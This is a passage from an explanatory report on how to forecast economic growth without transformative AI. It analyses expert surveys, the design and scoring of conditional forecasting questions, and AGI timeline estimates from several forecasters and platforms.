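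Weighting the AI experts' median growth forecasts for 2050 in each scenario by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios yields about 3.7 percent, but their median forecast without assuming any scenario is 3.0 percent. For economists, the figures are 2.6 and 2.5 percent. These gaps need not be mistakes, because one person's overall median can differ from the weighted average of their medians for each scenario, and taking medians across a group can also create a gap.

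Suppose three people think slow and rapid progress are equally likely:

| | Slow | Rapid | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Person B | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Person C | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Median | 2% | 3% | 3% |

Each person's overall forecast is the average of their two scenario forecasts. But the median overall forecast is 3 percent, while the average of the two scenario medians is 2.5 percent. These can differ because the person with the median forecast in one column may not have the median forecast in another.

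Putting a group's published medians into the identity that links conditional and unconditional forecasts does not reliably give the group's no-TAI forecast. Analysts would need to calculate each person's no-TAI forecast using means, and then combine the results.

### What the forecasters disagree about

Conditional forecasts can also show why people disagree. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects growth of 8 percent if it happens and 2 percent if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of 4.4 percent. Forecaster B gives it a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 6 percent if it happens and 2.4 percent if it doesn't, for an overall forecast of about 2.8 percent.

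If A adopted B's probability of rapid AI progress, A's overall forecast would fall to 2.6 percent, close to B's. So they disagree mainly about how fast AI will progress, which their overall forecasts alone would not show.

Karger and colleagues did something similar for the whole group by splitting up the variance of its forecasts. Variance measures how spread out a set of possible outcomes is, by averaging their squared distances from the mean. The calculation has four steps:

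1. Fit a bell curve to each economist's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, once for the unconditional forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
2. Work out what the same economist must expect if progress is not rapid. Someone who gives rapid progress a 14 percent chance, and expects growth of 3.3 percent with it and 2.5 percent overall, must expect about 2.4 percent otherwise. This step combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave no ranges for them.
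3. Pool all the economists' curves, giving each scenario its average probability.
4. Divide the variance of the pooled forecast according to where it comes from.

| Source of the variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
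| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Differences between scenarios account for only the last two rows, about 5 percent of the total. An economist who learned for certain that progress would not be rapid would still be very unsure about growth. For 2030, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) would fall only from 1.49 to 1.36 percentage points.

The reason is simple arithmetic. If p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the difference it makes to average growth, the variance between the scenarios is

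p(1−p)·d²

For the economists, p is 0.14 and d is roughly 1 percentage point, so differences between scenarios account for about 0.12 of a total variance of 2.2. For the two invented forecasters, the average p is 0.25 and d is about 5.4 points, so these differences account for 89 percent of the variance. The 5 percent figure therefore depends heavily on the economists' belief that rapid progress would add only about one point to growth.

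The rows on disagreement support the main conclusion that economists disagree more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. A quarter of them give rapid progress a chance of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter give it 20 percent or more. But if rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, that difference changes the overall forecast by only 0.13 points.

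Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides some disagreement about the pace of AI. A quarter of economists give slow progress a chance of about 17 percent or less, and a quarter give it 60 percent or more. But the median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 percentage points in 2030, so by a rough calculation this disagreement would add just one or two percent of the total variance.

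The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, also surveys a standing group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In February 2026, the median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the main survey. Yet both groups' unconditional forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5 percent.

#### How the 10 percent cap affects the results

When Karger and colleagues pooled the forecasts, they capped growth at 10 percent a year, so a forecast of 30 percent counted as 10. They did this to keep a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. The cap doesn't affect the medians, but it can change the variance a great deal.

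If nine economists expect growth of 3.5 percent under rapid progress and a tenth expects 30 percent, the cap lowers their average from about 6.2 percent to about 4.2. If all ten expect 2.4 percent without rapid progress, the cap cuts the variance between scenarios by about 78 percent. It cuts the variance among their rapid-progress forecasts by 94 percent.

So the cap probably doesn't explain why disagreement about AI's effects looks larger than disagreement about its pace. But it makes the arrival of very capable AI seem less important for growth than some respondents believe it is. This matters for a mean forecast of GDP, because neither the medians nor the capped variance shows how much probability the group gives to growth above 10 percent.

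### Is the disagreement really about AI?

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30, and the highest ones assume far more capable AI. Korinek and Suh, for example, get 18 points by assuming that machines can do every task within 20 years.

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, economists who now expect little growth would expect much more if they believed machines would soon be able to do all human work.

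The collected estimates offer some support for this. Among economists who have roughly today's AI in mind, Goldman Sachs's estimate of 1.5 percentage points is about 20 times Acemoglu's, but the two differ by less than 1.5 points. The estimates of 18 and 30 points come from models in which machines can eventually do all or most human work.

But these estimates mix forecasts with what-if calculations. The 30-point figure comes from Epoch AI's model, and Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he doesn't personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years. The collection also doesn't show what Acemoglu would predict if he assumed full automation, because each author chose their own assumptions about AI.

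Karger and colleagues asked the same people about the same scenarios. Their clearest evidence against Cunningham is the growth forecast. When economists assumed that AI could surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, their median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only 3.5 percent.

The survey cannot settle whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics. Two people may imagine different AI capabilities when they read the same description, and the calculation then counts their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this effect is small. According to the written explanations, respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming that AI would progress faster in thinking and slower in robotics than described.

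The problem is more serious for 2050. Economists who agree about AI in 2030 may disagree about how it will develop over the following 20 years, and the calculation also counts that as disagreement within a scenario. The 2030 results largely avoid this problem, but AI has hardly any time to affect growth by then.

The survey also measures disagreement among economists better than it measures the gap between economists and people who expect explosive growth. Few people who expect explosive growth took part, and the most extreme forecasters may imagine AI well beyond the rapid scenario. Economists could disagree with each other mainly about AI's effects, but with those forecasters about its pace as well.

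### Do three preset scenarios steer the answers?

The institute had already used the same three scenarios with its standing panel in 2025. A critic objected that even the slow scenario described AI close to AGI, and that respondents had no way to say they expected less. Calling so much progress "slow" might make it seem like the least a reasonable person could expect.

The critic also pointed out that wording can strongly affect answers. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events as examples.

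One of the panel's researchers, who was not speaking officially for the institute, replied that respondents only had to choose the scenario that best matched their view. Someone who expected AI to stagnate could choose the slow scenario, and someone who expected more progress than the rapid scenario described could choose the rapid one. The researcher said that adding scenarios would have made a long survey longer and the answers less careful, and that some respondents had complained that AI could already do everything in the slow scenario.

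The researcher agreed that the published results should make the "best match" wording clear, and the institute later revised its report. The institute also corrected a related mistake. Panel members had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario, but the report presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. The main survey doesn't have this problem, because its respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice.

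The reply explains how to classify a world in which AI stagnates, but not how to forecast economic growth in that world. "Slow progress" includes stagnation when respondents assign probabilities, but when they forecast growth under slow progress, they are likely to picture the assistant in the description. They might expect growth below 2.0 percent if AI stagnated.

The survey may also have steered the probabilities by showing respondents the average answers from experts on the earlier panel, which were 29.8 percent for slow progress, 47.9 for moderate and 22.3 for rapid. Economists then gave moderate progress 47.4 percent, though that could be a coincidence. To find out, the researchers would have to give some respondents different scenarios, or hide the earlier answers from them, and compare the results. The panel's researchers say they are running tests of this kind.

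### Why the slow scenario is not a no-TAI forecast

The economists' 2.0 percent forecast is for the slow scenario, which already includes strong AI. It therefore includes whatever growth they expect such systems to add, and is not a forecast for a world without transformative AI. Some of the AI in the scenario had arrived by late 2026. AI agents were often completing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI had gone well beyond the scenario in mathematics by solving famous open problems. Household robots had not yet reached the level the scenario describes.

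The condition also stops applying too early. It limits what AI can do at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast for 2050 covers 2045 to 2049. TAI could arrive in between, and some respondents seem to have allowed for that. Under slow progress, the top quarter of AI experts forecast growth of at least 2.6 percent for 2030 but at least 4.3 percent for 2050. A question that truly assumes no TAI would have to rule it out until 2050, as some questions on public forecasting sites are meant to do.

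The scenarios describe AI's capabilities, while TAI is usually defined by its effects. The typical economist expects growth of 3.5 percent after rapid progress, far below the 20 or 30 percent that some definitions require. By those definitions, most of the rapid-progress futures this economist imagines don't include TAI, so a no-TAI forecast should count them and would be close to the unconditional 2.5 percent. If TAI is defined by its capabilities instead, those futures are left out and the forecast falls to about 2.3 percent by the method in step 2. Both forecasts are above the slow scenario's 2.0 percent because they also include futures with moderate progress.

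## How is a question that excludes transformative AI written and resolved?

Someone who wants a forecast of GDP in 2050 without transformative AI (TAI) could ask for it directly, instead of inferring it from three preset scenarios. The question would need a trigger, an observable test for whether TAI has arrived. It would also need a date by which the trigger must not have fired, and a rule for what happens to the forecasts if it fires by then.

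### Choosing the trigger

A trigger can test what AI can do, measure what has happened to the economy, or leave the decision to a person or panel. The choice can change the question completely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts predicted various dangers to humanity. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, collects their answers about AI, including these medians for the superforecasters:

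| What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One AI system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and an Atari game | 50% by 2060 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI transforms the world as profoundly | 13% by 2070 |
| World GDP in some year exceeds 115% of its previous peak | 3.8% by 2070 |

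A forecast for 2070 that assumed no advanced AI would discard more than half of the typical superforecaster's futures under the first test, and fewer than one in 25 under the last. (The last two answers come from a survey after the tournament, which offered no reward for accuracy.)

Capability tests are easy to write but become outdated quickly. *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2022 Metaculus contest essay, summarises the site's test for "weakly general" AI. A single system has to pass as human in conversation, score above 90 percent on a language test, match the top quarter of students on a school mathematics exam, learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explain how it did all this. On 26 October 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters was September 2027. Someone has to run the tests on one system and announce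 the result, and a company with a very capable AI may see no reason to teach it *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Economic thresholds rely on statistics that governments already publish. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives a precise example. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter through the end of 2033 is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. Comparing with the previous peak excludes mere recoveries, since an economy that shrank by 15 percent and then recovered would grow by almost 18 percent without ending up any richer.

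The bettors also agreed to count only human beings as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Metaculus has handled the same problem by asking separately about GDP per person with and without "digital humans".

A panel can consider developments that a test or statistic was not designed to capture, but nobody knows in advance how it will decide. The contract between OpenAI and Microsoft used each kind of trigger in turn. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defined AGI by capability, as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 2023, according to documents reported on by the news site The Information, the companies had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate about $100 billion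 in profit. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI.

Six months later the companies stopped using a trigger for payments between them. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The companies wanted more predictability, which a fixed date provides.

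Whatever the trigger, a question should state it without the label "transformative AI". In the survey after the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 15 percent chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world GDP exceeding its previous peak by 15 percent. When asked about the same growth by 2100, without the label, the experts gave a median answer of 5 percent. An event can't be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so at least some of these 23 experts were probably responding to the label instead of the definition.

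### When the condition limits the answer

Defining transformative AI (TAI) by an economic threshold makes a question circular if the forecast is also about the economy. For example, if TAI counts as having arrived once annual growth exceeds 15 percent, the answer to "How fast will the economy grow in 2050 if TAI has not arrived?" cannot be more than 15 percent, because the condition excludes any higher figure.

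Sorting the thousand cards from the first section by growth rate would put the fastest-growing futures in one pile, whatever caused the growth. Even if AI had no effect on growth, there would be a gap between the piles that looked like the effect of TAI but came entirely from the sorting. The tournament's 115 percent definition doesn't mention AI, so fast growth from some other invention would count as TAI.

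The threshold also classifies futures poorly if the question is about the size of the economy. An economy of 100 units that grows by 14 percent a year reaches about 2,650 after 25 years but never crosses the threshold. One that grows by 16 percent in one year and 2 percent in each of the other 24 reaches only 187, but it counts as a future with TAI.

A forecaster who only wants to exclude explosive growth can still use such a threshold, but should write "if growth never exceeds 15 percent" and make no claim about AI. The circularity also matters less for questions about interest rates or employment, which the threshold doesn't limit directly.

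For a GDP question, a better trigger would measure an effect of AI other than growth. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *Will we have near-complete automation of the world economy before 2030?* asks whether machines "directly generate or facilitate" at least 90 percent of the value of world output. This trigger doesn't depend on a growth rate, but no statistical agency measures that share. The share may already be close to 90 percent if every sale that passes through a computer counts as "facilitated".

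Forecasters can compare possible triggers by how much they would expect to learn from each. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did this in *Conditional Trees* for the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecast if it did or did not happen. An event scores highly if it is reasonably likely and would cause a large revision.

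Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting sites. A question about revenue from deep learning scored 1.68 percent of the maximum possible, against 0.27 percent for a well-known bet on the Turing test. This suggests that economic measures make better triggers than famous capability tests, but the evidence is weak because it comes from eight people who answered difficult questions quickly, and those questions were about extinction, not GDP. The method also took a lot of labour.

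To be applied to GDP, the method would need an extra rule that excludes any trigger calculated from the variable being forecast. Otherwise, a search for informative triggers would return to the circular question, because the most informative trigger for a GDP forecast is GDP itself.

### By what date must TAI be absent?

A question about GDP in 2050 could assume that TAI does not arrive by the end of 2050, or by an earlier date such as the end of 2035. With the earlier date, forecasters would learn in 2035 whether their answers still counted. But TAI could still arrive later, as it could under the survey's slow scenario.

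Suppose a forecaster gives TAI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 40 percent chance by 2050. If it has not arrived by 2035, the chance that it arrives by 2050 is 20/80, or 25 percent. In the earlier example, the economy reached 164 units without TAI and 349 if growth rose to 10 percent for the last ten years. The forecast that assumes no TAI by 2035 is therefore about 210 units, 28 percent higher than the forecast that assumes none by 2050.

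Using 2050 for both dates avoids this but creates some odd exclusions. If TAI arrived in October 2050, it would hardly affect that year's GDP, but the question would still exclude that future. A capability trigger makes such exclusions more common, because AI could pass the test many years before it changes the economy.

### What happens if TAI arrives?

The simplest rule is to annul the question, or cancel it without scoring it. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates this rule with an example in which Tesla's board is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. People bet on Tesla's share price in two markets, one that cancels all bets unless the board fires Musk and one that cancels all bets unless he stays.

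Metaculus offers similar pairs of questions, described in its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023). The "parent" question is whether the condition will be met, and the "child" question is about the outcome. Forecasters answer the child question twice, once assuming the condition is met and once assuming it is not, and the site scores only the answer whose assumption turns out to be true. Metaculus later allowed child questions with numerical answers, so forecasters could give one probability distribution for GDP with TAI and another without it.

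As in the survey, the gap between the two answers does not measure the effect of TAI. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who believes mask mandates save lives but expects more deaths if the government introduces one, because governments introduce mandates when a pandemic is bad.

In a market, annulling a question also means undoing its trades. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) gives the example of a trader who buys €50 worth of shares, sells them for €75 after the price rises, and spends the profit. If the condition then fails, the market has to recover the €25 from the trader. It can avoid this by withholding all winnings until the condition is resolved, which for a question about 2050 could take more than two decades.

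The article's alternative is to let people trade on combinations of events. For GDP, one share could pay a dollar if TAI has not arrived by 2050 and GDP is above $40 trillion, and another could pay a dollar if TAI has not arrived and GDP is lower. If the shares cost 45 and 30 cents, the market gives a 75 percent chance of no TAI. The conditional probability that GDP exceeds $40 trillion is

P(above $40 trillion | no TAI) = P(above $40 trillion and no TAI) / P(no TAI) = 0.45/0.75 = 60%

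Nobody has to undo a trade, because a share that depends on no TAI becomes worthless if TAI arrives. The method works less well if traders think TAI is very likely. Prices of 3 cents and 2 cents also imply 60 percent, but a one-cent error that raises the first price to 4 cents changes the answer to 67 percent. The same error in the original prices would change the answer by only about half a percentage point.

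### Why forecasters may be honest but careless

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. One example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Suppose someone thinks that GDP has a 70 percent chance of exceeding $40 trillion if TAI doesn't arrive. If they report a probability of r, and q is their probability that TAI doesn't arrive, their expected penalty is

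q × [0.7(1−r)² + 0.3r²]

The part in brackets is 0.21 if they report 70 percent and 0.25 if they report either 50 or 90 percent. Multiplying by q shrinks every penalty but doesn't change which report is best. So annulment keeps the rule proper, whether q is 0.8 or 0.05.

But annulment reduces the reward for research. Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 minus $1,000 times the penalty, and pays nothing if TAI arrives. A forecaster who knows little would say 50 percent and expect $750 if the question counts. Research would move their forecast to either 70 or 30 percent and raise the expected payment to $790. The research is worth $40 if the question is certain to count, $32 if it has an 80 percent chance of counting, and $2 if it has a 5 percent chance.

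If there is only a 5 percent chance that transformative AI (TAI) does not arrive and the forecasts are scored, a sponsor could make the prize 20 times as large at the same average cost. But each forecaster's effort depends on how likely they think TAI is. People who expect it soon have the least reason to think carefully about a world without it, so the most careful no-TAI forecasts may come mainly from people who think TAI is unlikely.

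*Securities Based Decision Markets (2021)* states that traders in markets that guide a choice between actions have reason to be truthful only as long as every action keeps some chance of being chosen. Likewise, a forecaster who is certain that TAI will arrive by 2050 expects to lose nothing by answering the no-TAI question at random.

Other features of a scoring system can distort forecasts even when its basic rule is proper. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports a complaint that some Metaculus questions gave forecasters points for taking part even if their forecasts were as wrong as possible. This gave forecasters a reason to answer many questions but little reason to work on any of them.

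The parent question, "Will TAI arrive by 2050?", has a more serious problem because it can resolve yes at any time but can resolve no only at the deadline. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms (2021)* examines sites that multiply a forecaster's score by the fraction of the time the question was open that they took part. If a 100-day question resolves after ten days, someone who forecast on those ten days gets full weight instead of the tenth they would get if it ran to the end. This rewards forecasters for exaggerating the chance that something happens soon.

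For example, someone might take part only in the first five years of a 25-year question, and give TAI a 5 percent chance of arriving in those years and none afterwards. Their forecast gets full weight if TAI arrives and a fifth of the weight if it doesn't, so their best report is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 21%

### Questions that pay out decades later

Waiting reduces the reward further. At an interest rate of 5 percent, $40 in 25 years is worth about $12 today. Metaculus has scheduled its question about the gap between AGI and 25 percent growth to resolve in 2200, so probably none of today's forecasters will collect any points from it.

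TAI might also make the prize worth less to the winner, because people may be far richer or may no longer need money. This mainly affects bets that pay if TAI arrives. In the growth bet, for example, MacAskill's side stakes $1 to win $4, which would normally break even at a 20 percent chance of fast growth. If everyone involved valued money half as much in a fast-growing world, the bet would break even at a 33 percent chance. A no-TAI question is less affected because it pays out only in futures where money probably still works much as it does today.

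Catastrophes affect both kinds of question. Manifold's *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* cancels all bets if humanity goes extinct. If a no-TAI question had a similar rule, forecasters would have no reason to account for a nuclear war that destroyed both the economy and the forecasting site, so their GDP forecasts would be too high.

Some methods avoid the wait by comparing forecasters with each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, in which an organiser divides skilled forecasters into two groups that do not communicate and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to forecast carefully, the best strategy is to work out the true answer.

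An experiment tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers would become known. Participants under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth (2024)*, a review of such methods, the experiment had 1,284 participants, and those under reciprocal scoring spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those under the proper rule. But the review notes that the experiment was closer to a related method, which scores people against a stand-in for the true answer.

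Reciprocal scoring can also reward laziness. If three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree, they could all say zero. Karger, Monrad and colleagues argue that this won't happen if everyone knows that at least one of the others will make an honest effort. They also worry that people will ignore information that the other group lacks. Large groups help, because if each member has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, a group of 50 will miss it only 0.5 percent of the time.

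Larger groups don't correct a misconception that their members share. A forecaster who has good reason to think everyone overestimates growth without transformative AI will score worse by reporting a lower forecast, unless the other group is likely to come to the same conclusion.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, reduce this problem by paying people according to how close their forecasts are to that of a later forecaster who has more information. Their market has some chance of ending after each forecast, and the last forecast determines what almost everyone else receives. A sponsor could apply the same idea over several years by collecting forecasts for 2050 in 2027, then paying people in 2032 according to how close they came to a new panel's forecasts. The new panel would at least know how far AI had advanced by then.

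### Questions on public forecasting sites

Public forecasting sites mostly ask what the economy will be like after AI arrives. One example on Metaculus is *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual (2024) GDP growth?* On 26 October 2026, with only 35 forecasters, the median was 7.4 percent and the middle half of the forecast ran from 3.4 to 11.6 percent. In 2025, with 32 forecasters, the median was 9.4 percent and the middle half extended up to 23.3 percent, so a few new or revised answers can evidently change the result a lot.

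The trigger is the arrival of "AGI". The question belongs to Metaculus' series *Five Years After AGI* (2024), which also assumes that AGI has not caused human extinction unless otherwise stated. Metaculus has scheduled the growth question to resolve on 1 January 2036, which may be too early. Its forecasters' median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, and if AGI arrives even a few months after that, the five years will not be over when the question is due to resolve.

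The Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) is whether world GDP will grow by at least 30 percent in any of the 15 years after "human-level artificial intelligence". In 2025 its 174 forecasters gave this a 58 percent chance. That is hard to reconcile with the much lower growth forecast for five years after AGI, unless the boom comes later or the smaller group behind that forecast is more sceptical. The two questions may also have different triggers, so combining their answers is unsafe.

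Loose triggers make such comparisons even harder. Manifold's *When AI has achieved AGI, will U.S. nominal GDP at least double* allows ten years from a "widely recognized, public declaration" that AI has achieved AGI or passed the Turing test. Jensen Huang's statement that AGI is here might qualify, depending on how many people have to recognise it. Nominal GDP includes inflation, so it would double in that time if prices rose by 7.2 percent a year, even with no real growth. Three traders had put the chance of doubling at 72 percent.

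Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal*" market comes closer to describing a world without TAI. It lists 17 conditions for 14 February 2029, which the writer Freddie deBoer proposed for a bet with the blogger Scott Alexander. In April 2026, 66 traders gave these odds for some of them:

| Condition | Chance |
|---|---|
| Unemployment is no higher than 18% | 89% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
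| Productivity has not grown by more than 8% in any year or 20% over three years | 78% |
| No official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

Several measures together can detect a change that GDP misses. But none of these conditions refers to AI, so a financial crisis could make the economy "abnormal" too. The market also doesn't give the probability that all 17 hold. If they were independent, multiplying their probabilities would give 8 percent. The true figure is probably much higher, because one crisis or technology would probably cause several conditions to fail together, but it can't exceed 71 percent, the probability of the least likely condition.

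There seems to be no public question about GDP, interest rates or share prices that is conditional on AGI or TAI not having arrived. The closest is Metaculus' *Will we reach 2050 without the development of artificial general intelligence* (2024), which also requires no major global conflict. In 2025 its 99 forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that the world would avoid both.

This is a joint probability, so the chance of avoiding major conflict without AGI is this figure divided by the chance of no AGI by 2050. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that general AI arrives after October 2036 at 25 percent. The chance of no AGI by 2050 must be lower, which implies at least a 20 percent chance of avoiding major conflict if AGI doesn't arrive by then. But this estimate combines answers from different dates and groups, and perhaps different definitions of AGI.

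### A model question

The following question's trigger depends on who does the work. The median Metaculus forecast is that only 39.7 percent of the US population will be employed five years after AGI arrives, though just 28 people had answered by October 2026.

> Let G be US real GDP in 2050 divided by US real GDP in 2026. If the trigger has not fired by 31 December 2050, what is the probability that G will exceed each of 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, 3 and 5? The trigger fires if, in any year up to and including 2050, AI does more than half of the work that US employers paid people to do in 2026, weighted by 2026 wages. AI does a task if, mainly because of AI, people spend less than a tenth as much time per unit of output as they did in 2026, including time spent instructing and checking machines. A panel of three labour economists, two AI researchers and two official statisticians decides by majority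 vote whether the trigger has fired. It reports every two years and gives its final verdict by June 2051. Members may not forecast or bet on the question, and they choose their own successors. Forecasters also give the probability that the trigger will fire, and answer the same question about G on the assumption that it does. The sponsor scores only the answer about G that matches what happened. Both GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's third estimate for 2050, and later revisions do not count. If the Bureau stops publishing GDP, the panel chooses another series. If a disaster ends the statistics, G counts as below 1.25, and if AI caused the disaster, the trigger has fired. In 2027 the sponsor pays forecasters for predicting the median of a separate group. In 2051 it pays them a larger prize, adjusted for inflation, according to their Brier scores.

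Growth of 2 percent a year would make G about 1.61, and growth of 2.5 percent would make it about 1.81. A ratio is safer than a dollar figure because statisticians regularly change the year whose prices they use.

People could still dispute the result. The government publishes wages by occupation rather than by task, so the panel would have to decide how much of a nurse's pay is for keeping records and how much is for looking after patients. "Output" is also hard to define for teaching or childcare, where much of what the customer pays for may be the worker's time.

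Some futures would also be classified differently than many readers expect. If AI designed a cheap new source of energy and growth rose to 12 percent while people kept most of their old tasks, that would count as a world without TAI. If AI took over most of the work of 2026 and everyone found new jobs, that would count as a world with TAI, even if growth never rose above 2 percent. And if AI did roughly half of the old work, one panel member's vote could decide which set of forecasts the sponsor scored.

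## How likely is a world without transformative AI, and what else would be true in it?

Forecasters put the chance of reaching 2050 without some form of very advanced AI anywhere from under 25 percent to nearly 80 percent, partly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve and partly because they are forecasting different events. This probability affects how often a forecast that assumes no transformative AI will apply. It also affects what the forecast should include, because the less likely such a world is, the more likely it is that something unusual caused it.

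### When forecasters expect advanced AI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when AGI will arrive, made by members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in April and May 2026. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80 percent chance, with a median date of 2047.

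The research group AI Impacts surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and asks some of them about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports the latest results, from 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Their median date was 2042, compared with 2047 a year earlier and 2061 in 2016. But for the question of when machines could take over every occupation, the median was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so these answers are very hard to reconcile, and the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that even for a single definition, wording can move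 the date by 10 to 15 years.

People who study the leading AI companies closely tend to give much earlier dates, and several moved their dates even earlier in November 2026. That month the research group METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

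Outsiders cannot check much of METR's evidence. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company removed the most important data from the published report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses internal OpenAI data to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can complete grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied.

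In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, whose model of explosive growth came up earlier, debates Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors. Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself many times over with a fixed supply of computers and data. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is later than Kokotajlo expects, though in an earlier interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had expected AGI to take another three decades.

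### The probability that the condition holds

The panel's answers convert easily into probabilities. If AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance of no AGI by 2050 is

1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

The AI Impacts survey and Erdil give only a median date, so their rows in the table below assume that AI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Erdil's median is 14 years away, so his probability of no full automation halves every 14 years. The panel's figures for 2035 and 2075 come from straight lines between its published dates. The Metaculus figures use its forecasters' quartiles from October 2026.

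| Forecast | What has to arrive | Not by end of 2035 | Not by end of 2050 | Not by end of 2075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI for non-physical work | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| AI Impacts, tasks | AI better and cheaper at every task | 65% | 37% | 14% |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 90% | 78% | 62% |
| Erdil | Full automation | 64% | 30% | 9% |
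| Metaculus | General AI | 28% | under 25% | under 25% |

The 2075 column depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, so it deserves little trust. Someone who thinks transformative AI will come either very soon or not for a long time, as Erdil may, would assign a higher probability to no automation by 2075 than the table shows.

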